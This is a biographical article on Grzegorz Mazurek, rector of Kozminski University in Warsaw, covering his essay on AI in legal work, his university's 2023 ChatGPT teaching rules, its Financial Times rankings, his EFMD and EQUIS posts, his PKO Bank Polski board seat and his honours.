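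He based much of the essay on two American experiments. At the University of Minnesota, ChatGPT passed four law exams with an average grade of C+. Andrew Perlman, a law professor at Suffolk University in Boston, used ChatGPT to produce a paper of more than 15 pages in about an hour. Perlman wrote only the abstract, the conclusion and the prompts.

Mazurek concluded that lawyers would soon use AI every day for standard contracts, court documents and summaries of earlier rulings. He hoped cheaper legal services would help people who could not afford a lawyer in cases about debt, eviction or child custody. In his view, lawyers would still handle complex disputes, and a qualified person would have to approve the final version of any document.

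Several of his predictions came true within months. He expected the next version of ChatGPT to do better in law exams, and in March 2023 OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. New York City's schools dropped their ban on ChatGPT in May. In June a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had submitted a ChatGPT-written brief that cited invented cases, an error that human approval should prevent.

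Mazurek gave two reasons for requiring that approval. One was professional liability and ethics, and the other was that even the most advanced language models could not reason, set priorities or draw conclusions. The second reason no longer holds, since AI systems now produce original mathematical proofs. The first does not depend on how capable AI is, because a client who loses a case over a bad document needs someone to hold responsible, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

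The risks he names in the essay are over-reliance on AI, abuse, uncertainty about who wrote a text, professional liability and legal advice from a system with no licence to give it. He does not discuss bias or invented facts, although he reports Perlman's remark that some of ChatGPT's answers were problematic. He also does not discuss privacy. This is surprising because he had published two articles on personal data, and because he recommends that law firms use AI to analyse their own letters, opinions and court submissions, which are full of clients' secrets.

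He spoke about responsibility again on 5 November 2026, at a forum in Warsaw on business education in the age of AI. According to *Rektorzy* (2026), a report by the Polish science news service Nauka w Polsce, he listed courage among the qualities future leaders need. He said that AI offers many possibilities, but that people make the decisions and bear the responsibility for them.

Among the other speakers, Piotr Wachowiak, rector of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, expected future leaders to cope better with complexity and be more empathetic. Marek Kośny of the Wrocław University of Economics and Business said that managers would be unable to function without AI. He added that his university concentrates on building cooperation, which no AI platform can provide. Alojzy Nowak, rector of the University of Warsaw, pointed out that many successful leaders have no management training, and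 thought that how universities teach matters more than what they teach.

Mazurek's statement works better as a rule about responsibility than as a description of how companies use AI. Some of the systems in his 2019 paper with Jarek already set prices for individual shoppers or took payment without anyone deciding each case. A manager had still chosen to install them and could reasonably be held responsible for the results. It is harder to say how much of a system's work that manager must check. Mazurek answers this only in his essay on law, where a qualified person approves every final document.

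## What offices has he held, and what has he done in them?

Mazurek managed Kozminski University's international relations for eight years before he became its rector. As rector, he brought it into an international network of business schools and oversaw the university's early advice on ChatGPT. He has also joined the bodies that run EQUIS, an accreditation his university holds, and the supervisory board of a bank whose largest shareholder is the Polish state.

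### Vice-rector, 2012–2020

Mazurek was vice-rector for international relations under the university's second rector, Witold Bielecki. He was responsible for accreditation, marketing and internationalisation strategy. At a Polish university, internationalisation mostly means recruiting foreign students and staff, teaching in English and arranging exchanges.

Kozminski University's *University authorities* says the university became the most internationalised in Poland "during his tenure", but doesn't specify which tenure. This appears to mean his years as vice-rector, because the claim matches the internationalisation tables in Perspektywy's national university rankings for 2015 and 2016. Universities score higher in such tables for having foreign students, foreign lecturers and courses in foreign languages, which gives a private business school an advantage over a large public university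 that teaches many subjects mainly in Polish. The university had also held EQUIS accreditation since 1999, so the international work Mazurek took over was already well advanced.

He wrote about the job while he was doing it. In 2016 he published a chapter on managing an international university, with Kozminski as the example. In 2017 he wrote about how trends in global education affect internationalisation, in the book he edited with Bianka Siwińska.

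### How the university chooses a rector

At Polish public universities, an electoral college of staff and students elects the rector. Private universities set their own procedure, and at Kozminski the Board of Trustees appoints the rector. The Senate, the university's academic assembly, gives an opinion on the candidate. The board also adopts the university's mission, reviews its draft strategy and approves its accounts. It has 14 members, including businesspeople and professors, and a five-year term.

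The chair of the university's Board of Trustees has the title of president of the university. Koźmiński, the university's founder and a former rector, held the post until 2020. When Mazurek became rector, his predecessor, Bielecki, succeeded Koźmiński as president, and Koźmiński became honorary president but kept a seat on the board. The board appoints the rector and approves the accounts, so having two former rectors on it, one as chair, favours continuity.

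### The elections of 2020 and 2024

Accounts of the first election differ. Polish Science reported in May 2020 that the university's council had elected Mazurek "in a secret ballot of the university senate". Kozminski University (2020) wrote in its report on the handover that the Board of Trustees and the Senate had both elected him. The "council" is presumably the Board of Trustees, since the Polish word *rada* can mean "council" or "board". If the procedure was the same as in 2024, the Senate voted on its opinion and the board then decided.

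Koźmiński said the university was passing to "probably the youngest rector in Poland". Mazurek was 43.

Bielecki gave him the rector's chain and sceptre on 31 August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The academics wore masks and gloves, and more than a hundred employees watched online. In a short speech, Mazurek promised to continue the course set by his two predecessors. He also cited the Kozminski Decalogue, a set of principles that Koźmiński wrote when he founded the university, and stressed its principle that the university is the common good of everyone in it, including administrative staff and students.

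On 25 March 2024, the university's Board of Trustees unanimously re-elected him as rector for the term from September 2024 to 2028. He was the only candidate and had the Senate's support. He then chose his vice-rectors, and had to ask the Senate and the board for their opinion on his choices.

### Joining Yale's network of business schools

A week before the 2024 vote, the university joined the Global Network for Advanced Management, which the Yale School of Management founded. According to the network (2024), Kozminski became its 32nd member and its first from Central and Eastern Europe. Other members include HEC Paris, IE Business School in Spain and SDA Bocconi in Italy.

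*Yale's Global Network for Advanced Management* (Byrne, 2012) listed Kozminski among 21 schools that had joined the new network or were likely to do so soon. Mazurek became vice-rector for international relations that same year. Kozminski joined 12 years later, when he was rector, but it had probably considered joining before he took that office. The reason for the delay is unclear.

Members exchange students and lecturers and share online courses, teaching materials and databases. They also hold Global Network Weeks, in which students attend classes at another member school and visit local companies. Kozminski University organised Poland's first such week the year after it joined. The programme included a visit to the educational start-up Smart Kids Planet and a case study of the chocolate maker E. Wedel. Students worked in teams on strategic recommendations for Wedel, which they were to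 present to a jury of managers and Kozminski lecturers.

Jörg Rocholl, who chairs the network's steering committee and is president of ESMT Berlin, praised Kozminski for combining academic work with a practical perspective. Rocholl has his own tie to the university, which lists him on its International Corporate Advisory Board, a group of executives and academics who advise the rector, although he may have joined it after 2024.

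Membership gives students more choice, and it required other schools to accept Kozminski as a partner. It is less clear how many students benefit or whether they learn more.

### Advice on ChatGPT in teaching

On 12 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, the university published recommendations for its lecturers on generative AI. Kozminski University (2023) based them on honesty and transparency, so anyone who uses such a tool must mark exactly where it helped.

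The recommendations encourage lecturers to use ChatGPT in class, including in group projects, and to teach students about its errors and biased answers. Students may use it in research if they work independently and are open about using it. Lecturers should choose exam formats that still test what students know. The university does not accept text generated by ChatGPT as a student's independent work, and it planned random checks of written work using programs that estimate whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

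Mazurek said the tools would stay and that the future belonged to people who use technology responsibly and think critically. Aleksandra Przegalińska, then vice-rector for international cooperation, said the recommendations should encourage good practice and set limits. The two had already studied chatbots together in 2019.

The advice on examinations has held up better than the advice on detectors. A detector gives a probability rather than proof, and it can flag text that a student wrote alone. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, the month after Kozminski published its recommendations, because it was too inaccurate. Random checks may still deter some students, but a lecturer would need other evidence before punishing anyone. Oral and supervised written examinations avoid this problem.

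Kozminski acted early by Polish standards. In November 2024, 40 of a group of 57 Polish universities still had no published rules on generative AI. The science ministry has left the matter to the universities. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy student może korzystać z AI?* (2026), the ministry was not preparing national rules in October 2026, although it was becoming harder to check whether students had done their own work.

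### Financial Times rankings

The university also measures its progress by the rankings of the *Financial Times*, which compare business schools and their programmes. In its 2024 notice of his re-election, Kozminski University said that its position in them had strengthened during Mazurek's first term, but gave no figures. The results for 2026 are specific:

| Ranking | Place in 2026 | Change from 2025 |
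|---|---|---|
| Masters in Management | 43rd | Up 11, from 54th |
| Executive MBA | 63rd | Up 5, from 68th |
| European business schools | 40th | Up, by an unclear number of places |

The first result comes from HRstandard.pl's *Akademia Leona Koźmińskiego w światowej czołówce studiów z zarządzania* (2026), which reads much like a press release. It also reports that the master's programme came seventh in the world for career progress, which reflects how far graduates have advanced and how large their employers are. Money.pl's *Akademia Koźmińskiego w światowej setce. Awans o pięć miejsc* (2026) gives the Executive MBA result and notes that no other school from Central and Eastern Europe made the list. The European result comes from Money.pl's *Tylko jedna polska uczelnia w rankingu. Pokonała uznane marki* (2026), which says Kozminski was the only Polish school in that ranking.

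These are good results for a Polish school, but judging whether it has improved since Mazurek became rector would require its 2020 rankings. A rise in one year may only reverse an earlier fall. The university has appeared in *Financial Times* rankings every year since 2009, so he inherited an established position. In 2024 he said he wanted to create the best business university in Europe, and at 40th place it is still far from that goal.

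A ranking also doesn't isolate a rector's effect. The Masters in Management ranking depends heavily on what graduates earn and how their careers develop in the first few years. Teachers and deans influence both, as do Polish wages and employers' demand for managers. A school can also rise because others have fallen.

Most accounts of his rectorship come from the university or its partners, which have little reason to publicise disputes or failed projects.

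### Advising ministers and representing universities

From 2016 to 2018, Mazurek was a member of the Digitalization Council, which advised the minister of digital affairs. This was his first important public role outside the university. Early in his first term as rector, he belonged to an advisory council on work and development under the minister responsible for the economy, and to a team that evaluated international projects for Poland's National Agency for Academic Exchange. Since March 2025, he has been part of a team preparing a higher education strategy for the science minister.

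Law and Justice led the government during his first two ministerial roles, and Donald Tusk's coalition was in power by 2025, so ministers from both of Poland's main political camps have wanted his advice. It is unclear how much they followed it, because advisory bodies do not make the final decisions.

He has also represented Polish universities through their rectors' conference (CRASP), which in 2023 appointed him to the European University Association's expert group on innovation. By April 2024 he was on CRASP's committee for innovation and cooperation with the economy. He later became vice-chair of its committee on internationalisation, the subject he had managed as vice-rector.

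### EFMD and EQUIS

His most influential international posts are at EFMD, which awards the EQUIS accreditation. He was on its advisory board for Central and Eastern Europe by about 2021. He probably joined an EQUIS board between then and April 2024, since Kozminski University listed that post in April 2024 but not in its profile of him from about 2021. He joined EFMD's Board of Trustees in 2024.

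It is less certain when EFMD appointed him vice-president. Kozminski University (2026) announced the appointment on 17 February 2026, but PKO Bank Polski's *Submission of candidate for Supervisory Board Member by a shareholder* (2026) had already listed the position on 19 January. EFMD must have appointed him by then, perhaps in 2025.

The post was part of a reorganisation in which Eric Cornuel succeeded Alain Dominique Perrin, who had chaired EFMD's Board of Trustees for 17 years. EFMD also appointed five vice-presidents, three for regions and two for subjects such as AI and relations with companies. Mazurek is responsible for Central and Eastern Europe and chairs the region's advisory board, which identifies what schools there need and recommends priorities to EFMD.

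His work on EQUIS gives him a more direct influence on other schools. After reviewers inspect a school, an EQUIS board decides whether to accredit it, normally for three or five years. The university has called the board Mazurek belongs to the EQUIS Board, the EQUIS Accreditation Board and, most recently, the EQUIS Steering Committee. It says the Accreditation Board and the Steering Committee are responsible for accreditation decisions, so all three names may refer to the same body. He also takes part in accreditation reviews for EQUIS and AACSB, and in assessments under BSIS, an EFMD system that measures a business school's impact on its surroundings.

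Kozminski is one of about 221 business schools and economics faculties with EQUIS accreditation, out of roughly 15,000 worldwide, according to the university. Mazurek therefore helps run an accreditation that his own school must renew every few years. The university presents this as an advantage, saying in its 2026 announcement that he would help shape EFMD's decisions on accreditation criteria and that the appointment confirmed the university's own quality.

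Some overlap of this kind is hard to avoid, because accreditation relies on peer review and people who run good business schools are the obvious reviewers. The group is also small. Alice Guilhon, the dean of SKEMA, where Mazurek has been a visiting professor, sits on both an EQUIS committee and the board that advises him as rector. Kozminski first gained EQUIS accreditation six years before Mazurek joined the staff, so his position cannot explain it.

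Renewals during his time at EQUIS are more sensitive. The usual safeguard is for members to take no part when their own school comes up, and ideally to leave the room. The university does not say whether EFMD requires this, or whether Mazurek has ever had to step aside. His EFMD posts are good evidence of his standing among business school leaders, but without that information they are weak evidence of his university's quality.

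### The PKO Bank Polski supervisory board

On 19 January 2026 the State Treasury, which owns about 29% of PKO Bank Polski, nominated Mazurek for the bank's supervisory board. The shareholders' meeting appointed him the next day. In Polish companies, the management board runs the business and a separate supervisory board oversees it.

The biography the bank published with both announcements emphasises digital transformation, AI and his management of a university. It also includes the phrase "a particular focus on risk management", but that focus is harder to find in his publications, except those on generative AI and personal data. His knowledge of digital business is the clearer qualification, since banks now serve many customers through apps.

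PKO Bank Polski also stated that he had no business that competed with the bank and no seat on the governing body of a competitor. The heads of Bank Millennium and Citibank's Polish business are on Kozminski's advisory board, but this does not contradict the statement, because they advise him about the university and he holds no office at their banks.

The university's rectors often sit on outside boards. Koźmiński chaired or sat on the supervisory boards of several listed companies, and Bielecki served on those of the bank BGŻ and the insurer PZU.

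### Honours

Mazurek received four of his five main honours before he became rector.

| Year | Honour | Given by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Medal of the Commission of National Education | Minister of Science and Higher Education | Special services to education |
| 2015 | LUMEN | – | Leadership in university management, in the internationalisation category |
| 2017 | EDUinspirator | Foundation for the Development of the Education System | Work in education that brings positive change |
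| 2020 | Star of Internationalization | Perspektywy Education Foundation | Scientific research category |
| 2025 | Ad Rem Educational Award | – | – |

The details of the first four come from Kozminski University, which does not name the organiser of LUMEN. Two of the awards are explicitly for internationalisation, which suggests that people in Polish higher education thought well of his work as vice-rector.

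Two of his awards came from organizations that already had ties to him. The foundation behind EDUinspirator also helped finance the European-funded project he managed. Perspektywy, which gave him the Star of Internationalization, publishes the rankings that placed his university first and employs Siwińska, his co-editor on the 2017 book. The awards therefore don't independently confirm the rankings, though he may well have deserved both.
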